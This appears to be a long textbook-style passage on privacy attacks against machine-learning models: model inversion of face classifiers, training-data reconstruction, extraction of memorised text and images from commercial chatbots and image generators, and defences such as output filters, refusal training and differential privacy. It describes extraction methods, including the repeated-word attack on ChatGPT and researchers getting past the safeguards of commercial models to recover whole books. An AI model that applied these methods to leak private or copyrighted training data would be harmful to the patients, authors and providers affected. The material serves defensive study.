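The attack worked on simple networks. On deep ones, it tends to produce images that don't look like faces at all, according to Yang, Chang and Liang (2019) in *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment*. As with adversarial examples, a search through all possible pixel values easily ends at an image that the network classifies with high confidence but that means nothing to a person.

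Later attacks therefore search only among realistic pictures. The attacker trains or downloads an image generator, usually a generative adversarial network (GAN), which has learned from public photographs to turn a short list of numbers into a face. The list, called a latent vector, often has 512 entries. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, give the general objective:

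w* = argmin_w [ −log P_T(y | G(w)) + λ · L_prior(w) ]

Here w is the latent vector, G(w) is the face it produces, and P_T(y | G(w)) is the target model's confidence that this face belongs to person y. L_prior is a penalty for unrealistic faces, and λ sets its weight. With λ = 0.2, a strange-looking face with a confidence of 0.9 and a penalty of 3 scores −ln 0.9 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.705. A natural one with a confidence of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.5 scores −ln 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.611. The search minimizes this score, so it favors the natural face. An attacker with white-box access can improve w by backpropagating through the target model and the generator.

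The attack produces what Shokri and colleagues describe as an average of the features that characterise a class, not a photograph from the training set. With a face-recognition model, the result is recognisable only because each class is one person. When they inverted a CIFAR-10 classifier, the images for "dog" or "ship" showed no recognisable object. With a good generator, the attack on our X-ray classifier might produce a plausible scan with pneumonia, but the scan wouldn't identify any patient because the "pneumonia" class covers many of them. A hospital service that recognised patients by their faces would be much more vulnerable to this attack.

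### Inversion through an API

An attacker can invert a hosted model without its gradient in several ways. In Yang and colleagues' method, the attacker sends many public images to the API, records the scores, and trains a second network to rebuild each image from its scores. If the service returns only the top few scores, the attacker sets the others to zero during training. For instance, with two scores visible, (0.6, 0.05, 0.06, 0.2, 0.09) becomes (0.6, 0, 0, 0.2, 0).

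The target classifier recognised 530 people from the FaceScrub collection, and the attack used 195,727 public photographs of other celebrities. Querying the classifier once with each photograph would cost about $196 at Rekognition's list price. With 10 of the 530 scores, the attack network rebuilt a generic frontal view of the right person, even if the original photograph was a side view. With 100 scores, it also recovered the side view.

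This attack can therefore rebuild a picture that another customer uploaded if the attacker gets the scores for it, for example because the customer shared results from an app that rates faces. To produce a typical image of a person the classifier was trained to recognize, the attacker instead gives the network a score of 1 for that person and 0 for everyone else.

Other attacks use the scores to guide a search through the generator's latent space. MIRROR does this with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best candidates, and RLBMI uses reinforcement learning. Both need many queries. *From Head to Tail* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SMILE, which needs fewer. It sends 2,500 generated faces to the target, trains a surrogate on the scores, and inverts the surrogate using its gradient. The result is the starting point for a search on the real target, which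 takes another 1,000 queries per person.

The table compares the three attacks on a model that recognises 8,631 people. Costs are based on a price of $0.001 per query, and the last column gives success rates with two image generators.

| Attack | Queries for one person | Cost | Queries for 50 people | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRROR | 120,000 | $120 | 1.1 million | 24%, 45% |
| RLBMI | 80,000 | $80 | 4 million | 43%, 63% |
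| SMILE, best surrogate | 3,500 | $3.50 | 52,500 | 44%, 74% |

The strongest white-box attack in the same test succeeded 100% and 98% of the time, so hiding the parameters did make a difference.

If the service returns only a name, the attacker can still look for the middle of that person's region in the latent space. Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022) do this in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*. They generate faces until the model gives one the chosen name, and then test 32 points on a small sphere around its latent vector. The next step leads away from the points with other names:

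z ← z + α · (1/N) Σₙ Φ(z + R·uₙ) uₙ

Here z is the current latent vector, R is the radius, uₙ is a random direction and α is the step size. Φ is 0 if the model gives the chosen name and −1 if it gives another. Suppose the attacker tests four directions, (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and only the first leads to another name. The average is (−0.25, 0), so z moves away from the first direction. Once the model gives the chosen name for all the points, the attacker enlarges the sphere by 30% and repeats the process.

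Kahla and colleagues tested this attack on 300 of the 1,000 people that a model had been trained to recognize from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The attack succeeded for 75.67% of them, compared with 82% for the best white-box attack they tried. The success rate was 66% on PubFig83, a smaller collection, and 35.68% on FaceScrub. The attack needed 10,000 to 16,000 queries per person, which would cost $10 to $16 at Rekognition's price. Success on CelebA fell to 46% when the generator was trained on a different collection of photographs.

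Finding the first face may be harder when a service recognizes more people. When Li and colleagues sent 20,000 generated faces to the 8,631-person model, 65.9% of those people never received the top score, so a label-only attacker would have had no starting point for them.

Other attacks also work with labels alone. *Label-only Model Inversion Attack* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) estimates the missing scores from distances to the decision boundary. LOKT, as described in *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026), trains surrogates on the labels and then inverts the surrogates. *Unstoppable Attack* (2023) trains a diffusion model, which builds an image by gradually removing noise, to produce faces for a given label.

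Hiding the scores is a weak defence against inversion. Kahla and colleagues found that Yang and colleagues' method, which had access to the scores, succeeded for at most 2% of people when the generator and target data came from the same collection. The quality of the search evidently matters more than the amount of detail in the answers. Monitoring may help more, because these searches send thousands of similar faces, which stateful detection might flag.

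### Does the face look like the person?

All the success rates for these searches come from an evaluation classifier, a second face-recognition model usually trained on the same private photographs. An attack counts as successful if this classifier gives the reconstructed face the right name. But a reconstruction could transfer like any other adversarial example and fool both models without resembling the person. Li and colleagues noticed this while comparing SMILE with RLBMI, when the evaluation classifier was very confident about some of RLBMI's badly distorted faces.

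Ho and colleagues examined the problem in 27 setups. They showed Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose multimodal model, each reconstruction alongside four real photographs and asked whether the reconstruction showed the same person as the photographs. In a check with ordinary photographs, Gemini answered "yes" for 93.84% of matching sets and 4.41% of mismatched ones. Some of the rescored attacks are below, and all but the last are white-box.

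| Attack and private data | Source of the generator's images | Success by evaluation classifier | Success by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPA, FaceScrub | General photographs | 91.4% | 28.4% |
| IF-GMI, FaceScrub | Painted and drawn portraits | 72.5% | 1.6% |
| PLG-MI, CelebA | General photographs | 88.7% | 48.5% |
| PLG-MI, CelebA | Other people in CelebA | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Kahla and colleagues' label-only attack, CelebA | Not stated | 80.9% | 72.9% |

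The paper reports a false-positive rate of up to 99%, meaning that in one setup the evaluation classifier accepted 99% of the faces that Gemini rejected. Gemini rejected only about a quarter of the faces in that setup, so most of the reported successes also passed Gemini's check. For PPA on FaceScrub, however, Gemini rejected about 71% of the faces that the classifier accepted.

To test whether adversarial patterns were the cause, Ho and colleagues assigned random names to ordinary photographs of strangers. The evaluation classifier's prediction matched the name for 0.94% of these photographs, but for 89.04% of failed PPA reconstructions. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a failed reconstruction may still share a jawline or hairstyle with the person, while a random stranger usually won't.

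Measured against human judgement, Gemini also wrongly accepted 15.13% of failed reconstructions, compared with 43.70% for the usual method. The usual method therefore overstates how often reconstruction succeeds, but by less than the comparison with Gemini suggests. Human judges also confirmed that some inversions work, accepting between 53% and 61% of the images reconstructed from multimodal models in *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* (2025).

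Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) later argued in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* that standard tests can also make attacks look too weak. They scored the same reconstructions with two evaluation classifiers, one ordinary and one adversarially trained. For an undefended FaceScrub model, the attack's success rate was 82.3% with the ordinary classifier and 46.3% with the adversarially trained one. For an adversarially trained target model, the rates were 43.0% and 90.1%. The ordinary classifier can apparently miss real facial structure as well as accept meaningless patterns.

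Smith and colleagues also found that attackers had been using poorly tuned searches. Changing the loss and making the initial step size ten times larger raised the success rate against one defence from 10.5% to 69.2%, as measured by the ordinary classifier. The reconstructions also moved closer to the real photographs according to FaceNet, a separate face-recognition network, so the improvement probably didn't come only from fooling the ordinary classifier. These were white-box attacks, so an API customer couldn't simply copy them.

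The defence paper *Confidently Wrong* (November 2026) still uses the old metric, measuring success with an independent classifier, but it also reports distances to the private images.

### Recovering exact records

The best evidence that a classifier can contain actual training images comes from attackers who know far more than an API customer. Haim and colleagues, in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022), start from the weights. For certain networks that separate two classes, theory predicts that long training pushes the weights towards

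θ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇θ f_θ(xᵢ)

up to a constant factor. Here yᵢ is +1 or −1 for the two classes, and λᵢ is zero except for the training images closest to the decision boundary. In a classifier with a single layer, the gradient ∇θ f_θ(xᵢ) is simply the image xᵢ, so the weights are a weighted sum of those images. The attacker starts with random images and coefficients and adjusts them until the right-hand side matches the known weights.

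According to *ImpMIA* (2025), this method recovered dozens of nearly pixel-perfect training images, but only from simple networks with at most a few thousand training examples. The theory also requires networks without skip connections, which pass information around a layer, and DenseNet-121 relies on them. Even if the reconstructed images match the weights, they may not be the real training images. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) examines this uncertainty in detail.

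Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, assume the attacker has the trained model and every training record except one. For logistic regression, the attacker can then calculate the missing record with simple arithmetic. If the model is trained to convergence without a regularization penalty, the gradients of all the records sum to zero, so the missing record's gradient is minus the sum of the others. For a record x with label y (0 or 1) and predicted probability p, the gradient is (p − y)x for the weights and p − y for the constant term, so dividing the first by the second gives x.

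Suppose the known records' gradients in a two-pixel model add up to (0.06, 0.24) for the weights and 0.3 for the constant. The missing record's gradients are then (−0.06, −0.24) for the weights and −0.3 for the constant. Dividing the weight gradients by the constant's gradient gives the record's pixel values, 0.2 and 0.8.

Neural networks have no such formula, so Balle and colleagues train another network that takes the model's weights as input and outputs the missing record. The attacker can create training examples for this network by substituting other known records for the missing one and training a new model each time. Hardly any real attacker would know all but one of a hospital's scans. The assumption is useful mainly for testing defences such as differential privacy, because a defence that protects the last record from this attacker should also protect it from one who knows less.

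## Recovering memorised text and images from hosted generative models

Model inversion usually produces a typical member of a class, but a generative model, which outputs text or images instead of labels, can reproduce an actual training record. Suppose the hospital also has a provider fine-tune a hosted language model on its discharge letters, to help doctors write new ones. A doctor who types the first lines of a letter might get back the rest of a real letter, including another patient's diagnosis.

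### How a passage becomes likely

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the service picks one, usually partly at random. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

P(y₁ … y_T | prompt) = P(y₁ | prompt) × P(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × … × P(y_T | prompt, y₁ … y_{T−1})

If each token of a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.9, the passage has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. At 0.99 per token, the passage's probability is about 61%. A fairly small increase in each token's probability can therefore make a rare output the most likely one.

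An attacker can also repeat the query. If each attempt produces the passage with probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.5%, a hundred attempts give a 40% chance and 580 attempts give 95%. When p is 61%, four attempts give about 98%.

According to *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026), repetition in the training data raises these probabilities more than anything else. Each time the training program processes a passage, it nudges the parameters towards predicting that passage. A standard paragraph at the end of 10,000 discharge letters gets 10,000 nudges, while a sentence about one patient may get only one.

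Larger models also memorise more of their training text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, tested Meta's Llama 2 models on *The Great Gatsby*. They could recover 240 passages verbatim or nearly verbatim from the 7-billion-parameter model, 535 from the 13-billion and 4,324 from the 70-billion.

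A longer prompt helps recover memorised text because it rules out other continuations. "The patient was admitted" could begin thousands of letters, but the first 50 tokens of a particular letter may occur nowhere else.

### What counts as memorised

*The Files are in the Computer* (2024) defines memorisation as occurring when someone can reconstruct, from a model, a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of a piece of its training data. Extraction is the narrower case in which a user deliberately gets the model to generate that copy. A model can therefore have memorised data that nobody has yet extracted.

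Researchers usually test for discoverable memorisation by giving the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and checking whether it produces the other 50. Extractable memorisation covers any training text that an attacker can obtain with any prompt, even without knowing the training data. A match is verbatim if it is identical and near-verbatim if it differs slightly, for example by up to five inserted, deleted or replaced tokens.

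The way a test selects tokens and how closely it requires the output to match the source greatly affect the result. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, an early Llama model's most likely continuation differed slightly from the book, so a test that always takes the most likely token and requires an exact match would find no memorisation. Yet the model had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact text, and at least a 71.6% chance of producing either that or a close variant.

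Cooper, Lemley and colleagues also ran four versions of the test on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model. The table shows the share of passages that counted as extractable under each version.

| How the test treats the model's output | Exact copies only | Up to five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the most likely token at every step | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Counts any passage with at least a 0.1% chance of appearing | 1.42% | 2.57% |

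The length of a match also matters, because a short one can be a coincidence. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, compared Wikipedia passages from the same model's training data with passages from articles dated after its training. When the model had to complete only 10 tokens, it did so for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation could therefore be due to predictable text. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and almost zero. The longer test finds fewer matches, but they are much better evidence of memorisation. Researchers generally treat 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as the minimum.

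### Finding candidates and checking them

An attacker who doesn't know what the training data contains can generate many outputs, rank them by the probability the model assigns them, and check the top of the list. This ranking tends to favour dull text, such as a repeated phrase, so it helps to compare the probabilities from two models. Suppose a large model gives the tokens of a candidate an average probability of 0.95. If a small model gives them 0.9, the text is probably just easy to predict, but if the small model gives them 0.3, the large one may have memorised it.

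Commercial services often hide these probabilities, in which case the attacker can look for long passages that recur in separate conversations. For images, the equivalent sign is a caption that repeatedly produces nearly the same picture, even though the model starts from different random noise each time.

The final check is easy only if the training data is public. For a commercial model, researchers usually search large collections of web text that the provider probably used, or test books that were widely available before training ended. They also need to run the same procedure on text too new for the model to have seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues ran this test on a published method that searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a given sentence. The method found a prompt for a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also for a remark a basketball player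 made in 2026, long after the model's training, so success with this method is not evidence of memorisation.

A hosted assistant can also copy text from a web page it has just fetched, which looks the same to the user as memorised text. An outsider may be unable to check private records. If the hospital's model produced a letter about a named patient, the attacker might not know whether the patient was real or invented.

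### The first extractions

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and eleven co-authors recovered memorised text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Rijo reports that they checked 1,800 candidate passages and confirmed that more than 600 came word for word from the training data, including people's contact details. The candidates were the passages that looked most likely to be copied, so this proportion does not apply to GPT-2's normal output.

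Two years later, *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) showed that image generators have the same problem. Carlini and colleagues prompted the popular open model Stable Diffusion with the captions of images that appeared many times in its training data. The images they recovered included portraits and company logos.

They also trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10 and recovered 1,280 different training images, about 2.6% of the 50,000 in the set. But *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that this second attack needed a searchable copy of the training set and several models trained on different parts of it. An API customer would have neither. In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) worked under conditions closer to a customer's, extracting training images from Midjourney v4, a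 hosted service, as well as from open models. Webster's method also took far less computation.

Chatbots at first seemed safer, because their later training teaches them to answer questions instead of continuing documents. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got around this by asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, 2023). After several hundred repetitions, it usually drifted into unrelated text, a small part of which was copied verbatim from its training data. The attack made ChatGPT emit training data 150 times as often as in normal use, according to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024). Extracting people's email signatures costs around $200, according to a draft Council of Europe report cited by Rijo.

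OpenAI later stopped ChatGPT from carrying out such requests, but the memorised text remained in the model. Javier Rando, Florian Tramèr and others then fine-tuned ChatGPT through its public API and recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles (Cooper, 2026, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*).

### Whole books from commercial models

Early attacks on language models mostly recovered short fragments. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover 13 entire books from four commercial models (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They gave the model a sentence or two from the start of each book and asked it to continue. If it did, they kept asking for more without supplying any further text from the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the text when asked, but the researchers had to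 bypass the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

They compared the output with the real book. To avoid counting coincidental matches, they joined matching passages separated by only a few words and discarded any shorter than 100 words. The passages also had to be in the right order. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
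|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

These are single runs with settings chosen separately for each model to recover as much as possible, so they don't show which model is riskiest overall. Most of the other runs recovered 10% of a book or less, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced at least 94% of four books, two of which are still under copyright in the United States. Grok 3 reproduced only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, but that was still about 3,700 words.

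The evidence that this text was memorised is strong. A match of several thousand words can't plausibly be a coincidence, and the procedure failed on all four models when tested on a novel published in July 2025, after their training data ended.

The researchers notified the four providers on September 9, 2025, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By late November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface. When the 90-day disclosure period ended on December 9, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. These results don't show how well the procedure would work on models released since then.

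### Recovering text by fine-tuning

A customer with access to a fine-tuning service can change the model before trying to extract anything. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose. They then gave the models summaries of 81 other books and generated 100 outputs for each excerpt. They report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, including single passages of more than 460 words.

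Cooper accepts the long passages as real extraction but considers the 85–90% figure invalid, because it counts every match of five words or more. A competent writer with a summary of the scene could easily produce a phrase such as "two cups on the table" by chance. The summaries also supplied names, events and some of the original phrases. Liu and colleagues removed five-word phrases that also occurred in the prompt, but a model could still reassemble a sentence from words scattered through the prompt. Cooper also notes that Liu and colleagues did not run the full procedure on books published after the models' training.

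The paper's breakdown supports much of this criticism. When the models were trained on one author's books and tested on others', 76.6% of the words counted as reproduced were in matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in matches of 50 words or more. But there were exceptions, such as GPT-4o's results for the children's novel *Coraline*, where the longer matches covered 68.9% of the book. Fine-tuning can evidently bring back long passages from some books, but how much it recovers from a typical book remains unclear.

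Reading a novel this way is also expensive. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o outputs alone cost about $11,500, and anyone reassembling the fragments would need a copy of the book to put them in order.

### What the defences block

**Removing duplicates** from the training data tackles the main cause of memorisation. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) reports that extraction from Stable Diffusion succeeds more often for images with more copies in the training set, and that removing duplicates reduces it. Deciding what counts as a duplicate is the hard part. A shop may use the same photograph for a hundred phone cases and change only the printed design. No two of these files are identical, but the rest of the picture still appears in the training data a hundred times. Webster found that newer image generators reproduced training images largely intact even when their developers had removed duplicates.

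Models also reproduce some text that occurs only once in their training data. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, searched the complete training data of several open models for passages from the models' outputs. When the 7-billion-parameter model Comma generated text without a prompt, 6.6% of its outputs contained a passage of at least 50 tokens that occurred exactly once in the data. Removing exact duplicates would not have affected those passages.

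*Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (2024) reports that an attacker can double the amount of data extracted by combining different prompts, model sizes and training checkpoints, and that the increase is similar after deduplication.

With output matching, the service compares the model's answer with a list of protected texts and blocks long matches. This can stop straightforward copying, but a filter that looks for 50 identical tokens in a row will miss a copy in which every fiftieth token is different, even though 98% of the tokens match. Many near-copies arise without any effort by the attacker. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found 1,606 passages of *The Great Gatsby* that they could recover from the largest Llama 2 model only by allowing small differences. Under the test's settings, 80.3% of these passages had no chance of appearing in exact form. Some of the recovered versions differed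 from the book only in the spacing around a dash.

A filter can be made to catch text with different spacing or a few changed words, but it will then also block more legitimate quotations and standard phrases. Even then it will miss most paraphrases. "Her hepatitis C test in March was positive" and "She tested positive for hepatitis C in March" share no long run of words, but they reveal the same thing about the patient. For computer code, *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that comparing strings of text can miss leaks. A filter for the hospital's letters would also need a searchable record of the very information the hospital wants to protect.

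Google's service uses a filter of this kind. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiments, Gemini sometimes returned an empty answer with a notice about reciting copyrighted material, but the researchers could largely avoid this by changing how they made their requests.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests for protected text. It stops many ordinary users, and GPT-4.1 always refused to continue at some point, usually at the end of the first chapter. But it sometimes refused a request and later accepted the same one, so a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the text. Liu and colleagues found that the version of Llama 3.1 405B trained to follow instructions reproduced far less of the books than the original version, but fine-tuning restored most of what had disappeared. Their measure probably exaggerates the amount of copying, but the pattern fits the earlier experiments with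 ChatGPT and suggests that refusal training hides memorised text without removing it.

### Low averages and severe exceptions

Long copies are very rare in ordinary use. OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for text from news publishers suing the company and found 24 verbatim copies, a rate of 0.00012%. Rijo reports that the publishers' experts found similar or lower rates. When those experts tried to extract articles using more than 250 million prompts, they obtained parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works in the lawsuit.

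The publishers dispute the sample and, in The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI July 9 2026* (2026), ask the court to bar OpenAI from relying on it. They also accuse the company of deleting conversation logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Even if the rate is right, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 copies of these publishers' text. The search also covered only their articles, so it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT repeats other people's letters or personal details.

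The rate also depends on what users type. Barmina and colleagues counted how often outputs contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text:

| Prompt | Outputs with a long copy |
|---|---|
| Everyday sentences | 0.4–0.9% |
| Sentences similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt | 1.9–41.4% |

The highest figure comes from OLMo 3 32B, and most of the text it copied was code and coding exercises. Copies like these usually do little harm. All the models were base models, which lack the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, so the rates may not apply to commercial assistants.

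Memorisation is very uneven, so a low average is a poor guide to how much of a particular work a model has memorised. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on books from its training data, using newer books by the same authors to measure how predictable the writing was. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*.

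Much of that text would still be very hard to obtain. With 100,000 attempts per passage, an attacker could expect to recover about 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* exactly, or 18.7% if near-copies count. The rest of the memorised text would take more attempts, up to about 3 × 10²¹ for the least likely passages. The difficulty of extraction may also matter in court. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) expect US judges to treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if extracting it is straightforward.

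People are also affected unevenly. If the hospital's model had memorised one letter in 100,000, the average would be only 0.001%. But if the model assigned each token of that letter's diagnosis a probability of 0.99, anyone who typed the right opening would probably see the diagnosis on the first or second try.

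## Limiting what a model can reveal about its training data

Output filters and refusals leave memorised records inside the model. Differential privacy acts earlier, by limiting how much any one record can influence training. If a hospital's model would have turned out nearly the same without a particular patient's letter, an attacker can't learn much about that letter from the model, however many queries they send.

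### The definition

Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce different models. A training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means more privacy, and δ is a small allowance for cases that exceed the e^ε limit. This ε is unrelated to the perturbation budget for adversarial inputs, which is also written ε.

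Suppose S is the set of models that complete the opening of a patient's letter with "hepatitis C", and 1% of training runs without her letter would produce such a model. With ε = 1, and ignoring δ, at most 2.7% of runs with her letter would. With ε = 8, the upper bound is 2,981%, which sets no limit because it is above 100%. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023) say in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* that meaningful protection against membership inference needs an ε of about 1 and a δ no larger than one divided by the number of records.

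The guarantee also holds no matter what an attacker later does with the model, as long as they don't use the private data again. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) calls this property post-processing invariance. The guarantee covers every answer a hosted model gives, and it still holds if someone steals the parameters.

### Private training, step by step

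The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which changes the ordinary training update:

1. Draw a random batch that includes each record with probability q.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each record and shrink any gradient longer than C to length C. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add bell-curve noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the total.
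4. Update the parameters with the noisy total and add the step's privacy loss to a running account.

Clipping ensures that even a very unusual record changes the total by at most C, and the noise makes a change of that size hard to detect. After T steps, the account stands at roughly

ε ≈ q · √(T · ln(1/δ)) / σ

With q = 0.01, T = 10,000, σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives an ε of about 3.4. Doubling the noise halves ε, and training for four times as many steps doubles it. Developers normally use software that calculates a tighter bound on ε.

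### From ε to the chance of reconstruction

Suppose an attacker has narrowed a patient's record down to 1,000 equally likely candidates. Without the model, a guess has a 0.1% chance of being right. Let p be the chance after the attacker has studied the model, and take the "pure" case where δ = 0. The attacker names any given wrong candidate with an average probability of (1 − p)/999. Swapping one candidate for another changes only one training record, so the right candidate can come up at most e^ε times as often:

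p ≤ e^ε · (1 − p)/999, and therefore p ≤ e^ε/(e^ε + 999)

By the same argument, the limit for two candidates is e^ε/(e^ε + 1). This is also the upper limit on the probability of correctly guessing whether a record was in the training set when both answers are equally likely.

| ε | Highest chance with 1,000 candidates | Highest chance with two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 73% |
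| 2 | 0.73% | 88% |
| 4 | 5.2% | 98% |
| 8 | 75% | 99.97% |

An ε of 2 therefore gives strong protection against reconstruction but rather little against membership inference. A nonzero δ raises each limit by at most δ. Many DP-SGD guarantees cover adding or removing a record instead of swapping one. Under those guarantees, the limit with 1,000 candidates is e^ε/1,000, which is almost the same at small ε but useless when ε is above about 7, because it then exceeds 1.

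### Why real attacks usually do worse

The bound holds even against an attacker who knows every other training record and has a short list of candidates for the last one. Real attackers usually know much less. Balle and colleagues proved that if an attacker knows almost nothing about a record with d values, the chance of a close reconstruction shrinks exponentially with d, provided ε grows more slowly than d. In their experiments on handwritten digits, even a large ε defeated the attack with almost no loss of accuracy. At strong privacy settings, the attack produced realistic digits that were completely wrong.

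This is reassuring for a whole scan with 150,528 pixel values, but less so for one sensitive detail. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a photographed car with a four-digit number plate. The attacker only has to find the right one of 10,000 combinations and doesn't need to reconstruct the pixels.

Hayes and colleagues also calculated a tighter bound on an attacker's success rate from the noise and sampling rate, and found that two models with the same ε can carry quite different risks. They assumed an attacker who sees the noisy gradient from every training step, which an API customer never does. With ten candidates and ε = 4, the general formula allows a success rate of 86%. Their bound was about 20% when each step used 1% of the records, and their best attack reached about 15%. When each step used 99% of the records, the bound rose to about 35% and the best attack reached about 32%.

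*From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) computes a reconstruction bound from the noise and sampling rate of every run on the private data. A provider can also start with the bound it will accept and calculate the noise needed to meet it.

### What it costs

Strong privacy still makes image classifiers much less accurate. Hayes and colleagues took a network already trained on ImageNet and privately retrained its last layer on CIFAR-10. The privacy guarantee protects individual CIFAR-10 images but doesn't cover the ImageNet photographs. Accuracy was 61.88% at ε = 1, 89.09% at ε = 10 and 91.27% at ε = 100, compared with 93.91% without privacy.

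Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, cite similar figures from a 2022 survey of results on CIFAR-10. The best accuracy was only 60% at ε ≈ 1, and getting above 80% took an ε of about 8. (A later section covers how private training conflicts with robustness.)

The main example for language models is Google's VaultGemma, an open model with a billion parameters. *VaultGemma* (2025), its technical report, reports a differential privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The table compares the model's scores with those of GPT-2, released in 2019, and a newer, non-private Gemma model.

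| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Gemma 3's newer training recipe may explain some of the gap between the two Gemma models. In return, VaultGemma showed no detectable memorisation when Google tested it on about a million training passages, even counting near-copies. Every non-private Gemma model in the comparison had memorised some text.

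Training VaultGemma took 100,000 updates on 2,048 of Google's TPU chips, and each update used about 518,000 sequences. Batches have to be this large because the amount of noise doesn't depend on the batch size. The noise multiplier σ was 0.614, so across a billion parameters the noise has a length of about 19,400 times C. The clipped gradients of 518,000 sequences can add up to 518,000 times C if they all point the same way. With a batch of 500, their sum could reach only 500 times C, which is far shorter than the noise.

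Private training also makes models less factual. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim against Wikipedia. For articles on AI, 43.2% of claims by the privately trained VaultGemma were supported, compared with 51.9% for Gemma 3 1B. For science articles, the figures were 39.5% and 50.4%. Private fine-tuning had a smaller effect. GPT-J, an older open model, scored 37.7% after fine-tuning on the AI articles without privacy, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The untuned model scored 32.9%, so fine-tuning at ε = 8 apparently taught it nothing about these topics.

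Relaxing ε doesn't necessarily recover much of the performance lost to private fine-tuning. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026), one of Gemma 2 2B's scores fell from 0.926 to 0.871 when it was fine-tuned privately at ε = 3, and was only 0.874 at ε = 8. The paper still uses VaultGemma as its privately pretrained model, and Google does not seem to have released a successor. Google's follow-up work has concentrated on fine-tuning. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) presented this work, along with tools for auditing privately tuned models in the cloud.

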